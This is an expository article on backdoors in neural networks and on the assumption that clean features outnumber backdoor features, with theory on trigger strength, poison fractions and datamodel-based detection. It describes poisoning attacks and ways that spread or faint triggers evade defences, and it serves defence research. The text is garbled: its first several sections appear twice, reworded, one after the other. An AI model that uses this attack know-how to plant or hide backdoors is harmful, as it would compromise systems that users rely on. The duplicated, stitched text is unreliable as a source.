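# Feature-majority assumptions in defences against neural network backdoors

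## Backdoors, features and what it means for clean features to outnumber backdoor features

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a neural network, either during training or by editing the network's weights (the numbers that training sets). It makes the network give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed limit sign. It lost less than 1% of its accuracy on signs without a note. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish backdoors from attacks that only tamper with training data, because a backdoor attacker must also get the trigger into an input once the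 network is in use.

Many defences assume that the features serving a network's ordinary task far outnumber those serving the backdoor. The backdoor must then be unusually strong to control the network's output, which lets a defender detect it or cap its strength. Whether this assumption is right depends a good deal on what counts as a feature.

### One backdoor in detail

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give a simple example using CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added a small red square to 500 of the 50,000 training images, chosen at random, and changed the label of each to class 0. A network trained on this data learns the ten classes, and also learns to associate a red square with class 0. Anyone who knows this can add the square to a picture of a horse and make the network classify it as class 0. The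 red square is the trigger, class 0 is the target class, and the share of training examples that the attacker altered, here 1%, is the poison fraction.

Two numbers measure how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images of the target class from the attack success rate, since they would count as successes anyway. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch trigger, *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) reports an average attack success rate of 99.41% and a clean accuracy of 91.63%. Classifiers that had not been attacked scored 91.41% on clean accuracy, so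 a user who tests only on images without the trigger would see nothing wrong.

The red square is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and kept the label "cat". After training, a hat in a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat". An attacker who trains the network on the user's behalf may not need poisoned examples, and Gu and colleagues include the possibility that such an attacker sets the weights by hand.

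### Four meanings of "feature"

A feature is a unit of evidence that the model uses, and its contribution is the amount it adds to a class score for a given input. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between that score and the next highest. Researchers agree on these definitions, but they apply the word "feature" at four or more levels, and the counts of clean and backdoor features can differ between levels.

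At the shallowest level a feature is one input value, such as the amount of red in a pixel or a column in a table. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, trained a network to sort records of network traffic into benign and malicious from 121 such values. Their trigger sits in the values that come from a single packet field, the time-to-live. The network's units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, so for any one record the score before the final output step reduces to a weighted sum. The contribution of value *j* in record *i* is then

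φ_ij = β_ij · x_ij,

the value itself times the slope of the score with respect to it.

At the next level up, a feature is a patch of an image, such as the red square, or a word of a text. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of trigger in language models: a rare token, a natural phrase and a syntactic style. A rare token is one word among many, but a style can run through the whole sentence. So even when only input features are counted, clean features can outnumber backdoor features for one trigger but not for another in the same model.

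A feature can be a neuron or, in image networks, a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in the picture. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measured how strongly each channel reacts to a trigger by running the same test images through the network with and without the trigger and averaging the difference in the channel's output. In a network with a BadNets backdoor (the patch attack of Gu and colleagues), some channels reacted much more strongly than the rest of their layer.

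The fourth level is the learned direction. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to represent the activity at one layer as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Zeng and colleagues used a set of about 131,000 directions for one of their models. They define a direction's contribution as its activation times the extent to which it favours the target label over the original one. Like φ_ij, this multiplies a feature's activation by the strength of its effect.

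Zeng and colleagues' work also shows why counting features is difficult. They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. One direction had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model was given the trigger and at most 0.5 in the other three combinations, which makes it a backdoor feature by any definition. Another had an average activation of 52.9 when the poisoned model was given the trigger, but also between 26 and 29 in the other three. They label this direction "mixed". It is active in normal use and the backdoor also uses it, so anyone counting clean features has to decide how to classify it.

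The choice of level can reverse the result for the same trigger. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Blend as an attack that blends a translucent image into the input. If that image covers a whole CIFAR-10 picture, it changes practically all of the 3,072 input values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Yet at the channel level, Zheng and colleagues broke a Blend backdoor by removing relatively few channels. They estimated each channel's sensitivity from the weights alone and removed the channels whose sensitivity was more than three standard deviations above their layer's average. The attack success rate fell from 99.62% to 1.90%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.17% to 94.07%.

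No more than a tenth of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations above its mean (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives 1/(1 + 3²)), so removing at most a tenth of each layer's channels was enough to disable the backdoor. This bounds the number of channels the backdoor needed, but the trigger may have slightly shifted many others.

### The assumption

At a given level, a feature is clean if it serves the ordinary task and a backdoor feature if it carries the trigger's effect towards the target class. With *n_c* clean features and *n_b* backdoor features, the feature-majority assumption is that *n_b* < *n_c*, though most defences that rely on it need *n_b* to be much smaller. The assumption is useful because it implies that, for a few backdoor features to outweigh many clean ones, each has to contribute more than its share. Wang and colleagues reason similarly when they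 write that triggered inputs "defeat" the features of the true class, helped by ReLUs, which put no upper limit on a signal.

"Feature-majority assumption" is a description, not an established term. Researchers mostly leave the assumption unstated, so readers have to infer it from what the methods search for. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a candidate trigger for every class and flags a possible backdoor when one class needs a much smaller trigger than the others, so its version of the assumption is about pixels. ABS stimulates neurons to see whether they drive an output, so its version is about neurons. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020), ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to activate the backdoor, and it fails when activation takes a combination of neurons. *NNoculation* (2020) lists trigger size and dedicated "backdoor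 neurons" among the restrictive assumptions of earlier defences. Both are much stronger than assuming that clean features outnumber backdoor features.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without knowledge of how the data came about, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer", though nobody planted either feature. If they are right, a defence has to make some assumption to tell triggers from natural features.

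### Reasons to expect a clean majority

Attackers have a motive to keep triggers small, because a person who looks through the training pictures may notice a large, odd pattern. This argument about incentives works best for visible pixel patches. An attacker can also hide a trigger by making it faint and spreading it out. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists patches, but also diffuse patterns and geometric warps, which can alter most of an image.

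The attack must also preserve clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues model a user who checks the network on held-out data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a target. There is good evidence that clean accuracy does survive, but I would not put much weight on the inference that the backdoor must therefore occupy few features. Wang and colleagues' own figures count against it at the level of pixels, since a subtle chessboard pattern across the whole image left clean accuracy at 91.26%, almost the same as with a patch. Mixed features weaken the inference inside the network too, because a feature that both tasks share can still serve both.

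## Backdoors, features and what it means for clean features to outnumber backdoor features

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a neural network, either during training or by editing the network's weights (the numbers that training sets). The network gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever the input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier of US street signs that classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed limit sign. On signs without a note, it lost less than 1% of its accuracy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from attacks that only tamper with training data, because a backdoor attacker must also get the trigger into an input once the network is in use.

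Many defences assume that the features serving a network's ordinary task far outnumber those serving the backdoor. If so, the backdoor must be unusually strong to override the ordinary task, which lets a defender find it or cap its strength. Whether this assumption is right depends a good deal on what counts as a feature.

### One backdoor in detail

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, using CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They added a small red square to a random 1% of the training images (500) and changed their labels to class 0. A network trained on this data learns the ten classes, and also learns that a red square means class 0. Anyone who knows this can add the square to a picture from another class to make the network label it class 0. The red square is the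 trigger, class 0 is the target class, and 1% is the poison fraction, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, exclude pictures of the target class from this count, since the network would mostly assign them to that class anyway. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch trigger, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, report an average attack success rate of 99.41% and a clean accuracy of 91.63%. Classifiers that had not been attacked scored 91.41% on clean accuracy, so a user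 who tests only on ordinary pictures would see nothing wrong.

The red square is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and kept the label "cat". Hats in pictures of other things then pushed the model's predictions towards "cat". An attacker who trains the network for the user may not need poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues allow for such an attacker setting the weights by hand.

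### Four meanings of "feature"

A feature is a unit of evidence that the model uses, and its contribution is the amount it adds to a class score for a given input. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and the margin is the difference between that score and the next-highest score. Researchers use the word "feature" at at least four levels, and feature counts can differ between them.

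At the shallowest level a feature is one input value, such as the amount of red in a pixel or a column in a table. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, trained a network to sort records of network traffic into benign and malicious from 121 such values. Their attack targets one property of the packets, the time-to-live. The network's units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, so for any one record the score before the final output step reduces to a weighted sum. The contribution of value *j* in record *i* is then

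φ_ij = β_ij · x_ij,

the value itself times the slope of the score with respect to it.

One step up, a feature is a patch of an image, such as the red square, or a word of a text. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of trigger in language models: a rare token, a natural phrase and a syntactic style. A rare token is one word among many, whereas a style can run through the whole sentence. Clean features can therefore outnumber backdoor features for one trigger but not for another in the same model, even when only features of the input are counted.

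A feature can be a neuron or, in image networks, a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in the image. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measured how strongly each channel reacts to a trigger by running the same test images through the network with and without the trigger and averaging the difference in the channel's output. In a network with a BadNets backdoor (the patch attack of Gu and colleagues), some channels had a much larger average difference than the others in their layer.

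The fourth level is the learned direction. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity at one layer as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Zeng and colleagues used a set of about 131,000 for one of their models. They define a direction's contribution as its activation times how strongly it favours the target label over the original one. This has the same form as φ_ij, which also multiplies a feature's activation by the strength of its effect.

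Their work also shows a difficulty with counting features. They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger, giving four combinations. One direction had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model received inputs with the trigger and at most 0.5 in the other three combinations, so it is clearly a backdoor feature. Another direction averaged between 26 and 29 in those three combinations and 52.9 in the poisoned model with the trigger. Zeng and colleagues label it "mixed". It is active in normal use and the backdoor also uses it, so anyone counting clean features has to decide how to classify it.

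The choice of level can reverse the result for the same trigger. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Blend as an attack that blends a translucent image into the input. If that image covers a whole CIFAR-10 picture, it changes practically all of the 3,072 input values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Yet Zheng and colleagues broke a Blend backdoor by removing relatively few channels. They estimated each channel's sensitivity from the weights alone and removed channels whose estimate was more than three standard deviations above their layer's average. The attack success rate fell from 99.62% to 1.90%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.17% to 94.07%.

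At most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations above its mean (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives 1/(1 + 3²)), so removing at most a tenth of the channels in each layer was enough. The trigger may still have slightly affected many more channels.

### The assumption

At a given level, a feature is clean if it serves the ordinary task and a backdoor feature if it carries the trigger's effect towards the target class. With *n_c* clean features and *n_b* backdoor features, the feature-majority assumption is that *n_b* < *n_c*, though defences that rely on it often need *n_b* to be much smaller. The assumption is useful because it implies that if a few backdoor features are to change a prediction supported by many clean ones, each of the few has to contribute more than its share. Wang and colleagues reason similarly when they write that triggered inputs "defeat"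 the features of the true class, with help from ReLUs, which put no upper limit on a signal.

"Feature-majority assumption" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Researchers usually leave the assumption unstated, so readers have to infer it from what the methods search for. Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs a candidate trigger for every class, flags a class that needs a much smaller trigger than the others, so its assumption concerns pixels. The assumption in ABS, another defence, concerns neurons. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020), ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to activate the backdoor, and it fails when a combination of neurons does so. *NNoculation* (2020) lists both trigger size and the existence of dedicated "backdoor neurons" among the restrictive assumptions of earlier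 defences. Both are much stronger than the assumption that clean features merely outnumber backdoor features.

If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, defences against backdoors must make some assumption. They argue that without knowledge of how the data are structured, a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model predict "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer", though nobody planted either feature.

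### Reasons to expect a clean majority

Attackers have a motive to keep triggers small, because a person looking through the training images may notice a large, odd pattern. This argument from incentives works best for visible, pixel-level patches. An attacker can also hide a trigger by making it faint and spreading it out. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists patches, diffuse patterns and geometric warps, and these last two kinds of trigger can alter most of an image.

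A backdoor must also preserve clean accuracy, because Gu and colleagues model a user who tests the network on held-out data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a target. Backdoored networks have been observed to keep their clean accuracy, but it is an inference that the backdoor must therefore occupy few features. Wang and colleagues' own figures count against this inference at the level of pixels, since a subtle chessboard pattern across the whole image left clean accuracy at 91.26%, almost the same as with a patch. Mixed features also weaken the inference inside the network, because a feature the backdoor uses can still serve the clean task.

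The size of the ordinary task is another reason to expect clean features to outnumber backdoor features. Telling ten kinds of object apart takes many sorts of evidence, while a backdoor only has to recognise one pattern and push the model towards one class. Khaddaj and colleagues add that many of the features a model needs to generalise occur in only a few examples. This is again only an argument, and although it gives a reason to expect many clean features, ordinary training doesn't limit how many neurons may come to respond to the trigger.

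The most direct evidence comes from inside backdoored networks. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) cites findings that some neurons respond only to the trigger, and that networks learn the backdoor early in training and much faster than normal features. *MM-BD* (2022) builds on the observation that a backdoor gives a subset of neurons in each layer abnormally large activations. The outlying channels that Zheng and colleagues describe are similar evidence. All of this agrees with the assumption, but "subset" does not specify how many neurons are involved, and the type of attack matters. Zeng and colleagues found that dirty-label backdoors rely mainly on directions that activate when the poisoned model receives the trigger, while clean-label backdoors rely more on mixed directions and on ones that poisoned training had altered even for inputs without a trigger.

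### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse with it

The poison fraction counts training examples, so a small one does not imply few backdoor features. Zheng and colleagues put the Blend trigger into 5% of the training images and got an attack success rate of 100%. The poisoned images were a small minority, but a trigger of this kind can change nearly every pixel of each one. A large number of poisoned images can also carry a small trigger. At a poison fraction of 10%, an attacker relabels 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. If they all come from other classes, they match the number of genuine images in the target class, but a patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers only 9 of the 1,024 pixels in each. Some provable defences vote among models trained on different examples, and they limit the number of poisoned examples, not the number of backdoor features.

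Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Its strength is how much the model's output changes, on images that have the feature, when one more such image is added to the training set. A whole trigger therefore counts as a single feature, however many pixels or neurons it takes up, and its size does not determine its strength. A Blend trigger could be the strongest feature in a dataset while covering every pixel. A hat on a cat picture covers a small area, but it need not be stronger than every feature already in the dataset, including the tennis ball.

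Other defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the network's internal activity. Høyheim and colleagues assume both clustering and a narrow backdoor. They expect the trigger to act through specific paths in the network and the contributions of poisoned records to group together. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in many cases poisoned images do not separate clearly from clean images of the target class. Xu and colleagues found that the BadNets patch, which covers few pixels, may leave only a small difference in the internal features, so BTI-DBF, a defence that looks for a prominent difference, can miss it. Conversely, a trigger that shifted most neurons in the same direction would put the poisoned examples in their own cluster, even though clean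 features would be the minority.

Theoretical analyses start from the assumption that most features are clean. They derive how much a minority of features must contribute to change a prediction, and prove guarantees that hold while most features stay clean. Researchers test the assumption itself by measuring how many features carry a backdoor. Other experiments test particular defences against narrow and widespread backdoors, and surveys and large comparisons cover many defences and attacks.

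## Theory: how strong a minority of features must be to change a prediction

In a simple additive model, it is easy to calculate how much more than a clean feature each backdoor feature must contribute.

### The flipping condition

Suppose a model adds up evidence from *n* features, and *k* of them carry the backdoor. On an input with the trigger, each of the *n* − *k* clean features adds *c* to the margin of the true class over the target class, and each backdoor feature subtracts *b*. The margin is then

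(n − k)c − kb,

and the target class overtakes the true class when *kb* > (*n* − *k*)*c*, or

b/c > (n − k)/k.

If a picture is divided into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and the trigger covers a 2-by-2 block, or about 8% of the patches, then *n* = 49 and *k* = 4. Each backdoor patch must therefore contribute more than 45/4 = 11.25 times as much as a clean patch, so a defender might hope to find the backdoor by looking for outliers.

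The required ratio falls quickly as the trigger spreads:

| Backdoor features out of 49 | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 4 | 11.25 |
| 7 | 6 |
| 13 | 2.77 |
| 24 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.96 |

With 24 backdoor features, clean features are still in the majority, but a backdoor feature needs to be only about 4% stronger than a clean one to change the prediction. When the majority is this narrow, a defender has almost no difference in strength to detect.

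An attacker can meet the condition by raising *b*, raising *k* or lowering *c*. Going from four trigger patches to eight lowers the required ratio by more than half, from 11.25 to 5.1, because each new trigger patch also covers a clean one. If the attacker instead halves *c*, the original four patches need only 5.6 times its old value. A translucent trigger does all three to some degree. If it replaces 10% of every pixel's value, then in a linear model it shrinks every clean contribution by 10% and adds backdoor evidence everywhere. Each pixel is then both a clean feature and a backdoor feature, so *n* − *k* and *k* are no longer separate counts.

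### What a cap does

A defender who doesn't know which features are clean can still limit all of them. If no feature may contribute more than *r* times *c*, the attacker's best option is *b* = *rc*, and the flipping condition becomes

k > n/(1 + r).

With *n* = 49 and *r* = 3, the attacker needs at least 13 features (the threshold is 12.25). With *r* = 1, the attacker needs 25, which is a majority. Once features reach the cap, the attacker can gain only by adding more of them. PatchGuard and certified voting schemes use limits of this kind to prove guarantees, and activation clipping applies them inside trained networks.

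### Where the additive model fails

These numbers depend on every clean feature contributing the same amount. Suppose instead that five of the 45 clean features contribute 5 each and the other forty contribute 0.5 each, so the average is still 1. Capping every feature at 1 cuts the clean total from 45 to 25, so an attacker can change the prediction with 26 backdoor features at the cap, far fewer than the 45 clean ones. The cap also removes nearly half of the evidence for the right answer on inputs without a trigger.

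Some clean features may also favour the target class. A picture of a cat contains evidence for "dog", such as fur and four legs. If 30 of the 45 clean patches favour the true class and 15 favour the target class, the clean margin is only 15*c*, and four backdoor patches need a ratio of 3.75 instead of 11.25.

Correlation between clean features makes it easier for an attacker to change a small share of predictions, but harder to change most of them. Suppose each of the 45 clean features contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs, and four backdoor features contribute 6 each. The backdoor total of 24 is about half of what an average input requires. If the clean contributions vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of about 3.4 and almost never falls below 24. If they rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 22.5, and (for a normal distribution)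 the attack works on about 18% of inputs. To change the prediction on 90% of inputs, however, each backdoor feature must contribute about 18.5 when the clean features move together, but only 12.3 when they are independent.

Nonlinear layers cause a deeper problem, because a feature's contribution may depend on which other features are present. For example, a ReLU unit might add up four trigger patches, each worth 1 if present, subtract 3, and have an output weight of 60 towards the target class. With all four patches the unit contributes 60, enough to overcome 45 clean patches, but with three or fewer it contributes nothing. A defence that tests features one at a time can therefore find that none of the patches is strong or that all of them are, depending on the test. Adding any single patch to a clean picture has no effect, while removing any single patch from the complete trigger changes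 the margin by 60.

### How training gives the trigger its weight

The flipping condition takes *b* as given, but an attacker who poisons data doesn't choose *b* directly, because training sets it. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) studies this for a linear model, as the theoretical basis of a method that looks for backdoors using only a network's predicted labels. The paper proves that as the number of poisoned examples grows, the model's weight concentrates on the input values that the trigger occupies.

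The model's score is a weighted sum of the input values, θ·*x*, with the weights θ fitted by least squares. To make a poisoned example, the attacker takes an ordinary input, overwrites certain values with a fixed pattern, the trigger, and changes the label to the target, *y*. The trigger values and the label are the same in every poisoned example, while all other values vary around zero. Those other values have no linear relationship with the label, so their best weight on the poisoned data alone is zero. If the number of clean examples stays fixed, the poisoned examples increasingly dominate the fit as more are added, and the weights outside the trigger approach zero.

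The proof then turns to a defender who searches for a small change μ that would bring an input's score to *y*. The gradient of the squared error (θ·(*x* + μ) − *y*)² with respect to μ is always a multiple of θ. Gradient descent that starts from μ = 0 therefore moves μ along θ, and μ ends up concentrated on the trigger as well. In symbols, with *N* poisoned examples,

(sum of |μ| outside the trigger) / (sum of |μ| everywhere) → 0 as N → ∞.

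The result holds for a linear model with squared error, inputs that average zero, and a trigger that always overwrites the same values with the same pattern. The proof also omits the penalty on the size of μ that the detection method uses. The most demanding condition is that *N* goes to infinity. With a fixed number of clean examples, this means that practically all of the training data is poisoned, whereas Guo and colleagues poisoned around 10% in their experiments.

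A special case gives an idea of what happens at realistic poison fractions. Suppose the input values are uncorrelated and have variance σ² in clean data, the trigger sets *k* values to δ, and those *k* values carry no evidence for the ordinary task. Solving the same least-squares equations at poison fraction *p*, every clean weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − *p*, so at 10% poison the clean weights keep 90% of their size. The trigger's total contribution to the score is

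y · E/(1 + E), where E = pkδ² / ((1 − p)σ²).

For a single trigger value three standard deviations in size, poisoning 10% of the training data gives *E* = 1, and the trigger alone moves the score halfway to *y*. The clean weights hardly change, and the backdoor works because training has given the trigger its own weight.

Only the product *k*δ² matters in this formula, so narrow triggers have no advantage. An attacker can spread a 4-by-4 trigger over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, make each pixel's change eight times fainter, and get the same total effect, with each pixel contributing 64 times less. The lemma of Guo and colleagues does not require a small trigger either. If the trigger covered half of the picture, μ would still concentrate on that half, but without a sharp peak. The peak that AEVA looks for depends on the separate assumption that triggers cover few pixels.

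They defend that assumption by arguing that a faint trigger over the whole picture makes a network too sensitive to be useful. They trained networks with a 10%-opaque pattern over entire CIFAR-10 pictures, then added slight random noise to normal pictures. The networks misclassified 67.8% of these as the target class, compared with 1.41% when the pattern covered 4 by 4 pixels and 0.2% for a clean network. Their explanation of this result seems incomplete. They reason that because a small change flips the label, the network must react strongly to small changes in general. But a trigger's changes can all push the prediction in the same direction, while random changes to thousands of values mostly cancel out, so a network could react strongly to a trigger and weakly to noise.

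Guo and colleagues also extend the lemma to kernel regression, which predicts from the labels of nearby training examples and resembles a neural network of infinite width. The extended result is weaker because it shows only that the average change outside the trigger goes to zero, which could happen if positive and negative changes cancel.

The evidence for real networks is experimental. In a CIFAR-10 network with a 4-by-4 trigger, the perturbation towards the target class had a clear peak where the trigger would be. But when Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 perturbations, about 47% of the peaks for the target class were no higher than peaks for unaffected classes. Their method therefore takes the highest peak from several inputs. If the inputs are independent, the chance that none of six gives a higher peak for the target class is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. On 64-by-64 pictures, the method stopped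 working once triggers reached about 14 by 14 pixels, so the peak disappears even though the trigger covers less than 5% of the picture.

### Trigger strength and the poison fraction

In the linear case above, *E* depends on both the amount of poison and the strength of the trigger, so an attacker with less poison can compensate with a stronger trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, September 2026) shows how this trade-off changes when a model can learn a feature of its own. It considers two classes whose examples form Gaussian clouds around opposite points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those examples by α in a fixed direction (the trigger), and relabels them as the other class.

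The model is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + constant.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's component along a direction *u* and multiplies it by a weight β, which is set by training. β is zero unless feature learning occurs, in which case *u* lines up with the trigger (after an adjustment for the shape of the noise) and the squared term detects the trigger.

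In the linear version, poisoning tilts *w* against the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger moves an input a distance α in that direction, so its effect on the margin is proportional to πα². To keep this effect constant as π falls, α has to grow as π^(−1/2). In the feature-learning version, training sets β in proportion to πα², and a triggered input has a squared term of about α². The effect is proportional to their product, πα⁴, so α only has to grow as π^(−1/4).

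If an attacker cuts the amount of poison to a sixteenth, the trigger must become 16^(1/2) = 4 times stronger without feature learning and 16^(1/4) = 2 times stronger with it. If a clean model separates the classes with 93% accuracy and the attacker wants 90% of triggered inputs to succeed, the formulas for small π give a required trigger strength at π = 1% of about 25 standard deviations of the noise without feature learning and about 6 with it. The sixteenfold cut raises these to about 100 and 12. Clean accuracy barely changes in either case because the effect on it is of order π².

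The analysis also corrects the additive model's prediction that an attacker who keeps raising *b* always wins. Training instead reduces the weights when the trigger becomes very large, because least squares fits the score to the target label and does not push it beyond. The attack success rate therefore levels off below 100%, at the same ceiling with and without feature learning. For small π, the ceiling given by the formula is never below 97.7%, so it offers the defender little protection.

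The exact exponents depend on Gaussian noise, least-squares training on unlimited data and a *u* that points in the ideal direction. Seddik and Seddik tested the last assumption by training *u* together with everything else. The trained *u* reached 95% of the ideal overlap with a weak trigger and 64% with a strong one. By their estimate, the attacker can use the less demanding π^(−1/4) route once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, or 32% at π = 1%, so imperfect alignment doesn't seem to undermine the result.

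The tests on image data give the theory limited support. Seddik and Seddik fitted exponents near −1/2 and −1/4 for pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and two simpler image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). But they took only the averages and covariances from the images and drew artificial Gaussian data to match, so the agreement with the theory mostly confirms the algebra. On MNIST with 1% poison and a weak trigger, they report attack success rates of 97% with feature learning and 15% without. The clean accuracies were 97% and 85%, although they should be equal under the theory, so the two models differed in more than their response to the trigger. Better evidence comes from a neural network that they trained with its features either frozen or free to change. A smaller trigger was enough when the features could change, at every poison fraction and on all four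 datasets, one of which was synthetic. This supports the claim that feature learning helps the attacker, but it doesn't support a particular exponent.

They suggest that the theory explains a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grow. The theory explains this only in part, because if the data grow sixteenfold but the number of poisoned documents does not change, π falls sixteenfold and the attacker should still need a trigger twice as strong.

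These scaling laws assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the two classes. If the trigger points partly towards the target class, the attacker may not need to poison any training data. In the example with 93% clean accuracy, a trigger of 6 standard deviations that has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction of the target class would fool a clean model 93% of the time.

### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

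Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball is a trigger of this last kind, since it works on models that nobody attacked. They use it to challenge the idea that poisoned examples are outliers. Statisticians can find planted data points when they know something about the clean data, for example that it is close to Gaussian, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Natural features can be rare, small or strongly predictive of one class, so a defender who must allow for any possible natural feature must also allow for the trigger.

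This is an argument with examples, not a formal impossibility theorem. It applies only to a defender who knows nothing about the data beyond the training set. Someone who knows what cats are can tell that a hat is poor evidence of a cat, but that knowledge comes from outside the training set. An attacker can also try to violate any assumption that a defence makes. For example, one family of defences assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, and a well-made clean-label attack can violate this assumption.

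In Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature, "strength" means neither *b* nor α. For a given feature, let *g*(*m*) be the average margin on examples that have the feature, after training on a random subset of the data with exactly *m* such examples. The example under test is never in the subset, and for a poisoned example the margin treats the attacker's label as correct. The feature's strength at *m* is

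s(m) = g(m + 1) − g(m).

Training on a picture of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with other pictures of that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature because training on one more picture with grass in it changes the model little.

The assumption is that, if there are *P* poisoned examples, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with *P* examples by some fixed gap. The strengths are compared at a single value of *m*, usually *P*/2 because the models train on random halves of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by the attack's success. The margin towards the target class is low without poisoned examples and high with all *P* of them. The increases from adding each poisoned example must sum to the whole rise, so the strength must be large for some value of *m*.

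This justification has two gaps. Strength can be large somewhere between 0 and *P* without being large at *P*/2, and a trigger can be strong without being stronger than every natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues answer the second point by saying that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to flag the trigger first. That is a fair point about what counts as a backdoor, but it doesn't help a defender who removes the pictures of tennis balls and leaves the attacker's trigger in place.

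### Detecting the strongest feature

Measuring strength directly would require knowing which examples share the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this by training 100,000 models per experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each training example, they then fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin on that example from which other examples were in the subset. Its weights measure how much each of the other examples helps or harms that prediction. A feature's strength is approximately the average weight that examples with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that examples without the feature have on those with it.

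Poisoned examples should help one another, because training on one example with the red square helps the model predict the others. The defender therefore searches for the group with the largest total of mutual weights, after correcting for examples that help everything. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the datamodels are accurate enough and the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough gap. Finding the best group exactly is computationally infeasible and requires knowing *P*, so they instead try several group sizes, starting from random groups and swapping examples in and out as long as the total improves. Examples that appear often in the resulting groups get high scores. The defender removes the 10% of examples with the highest scores and trains again.

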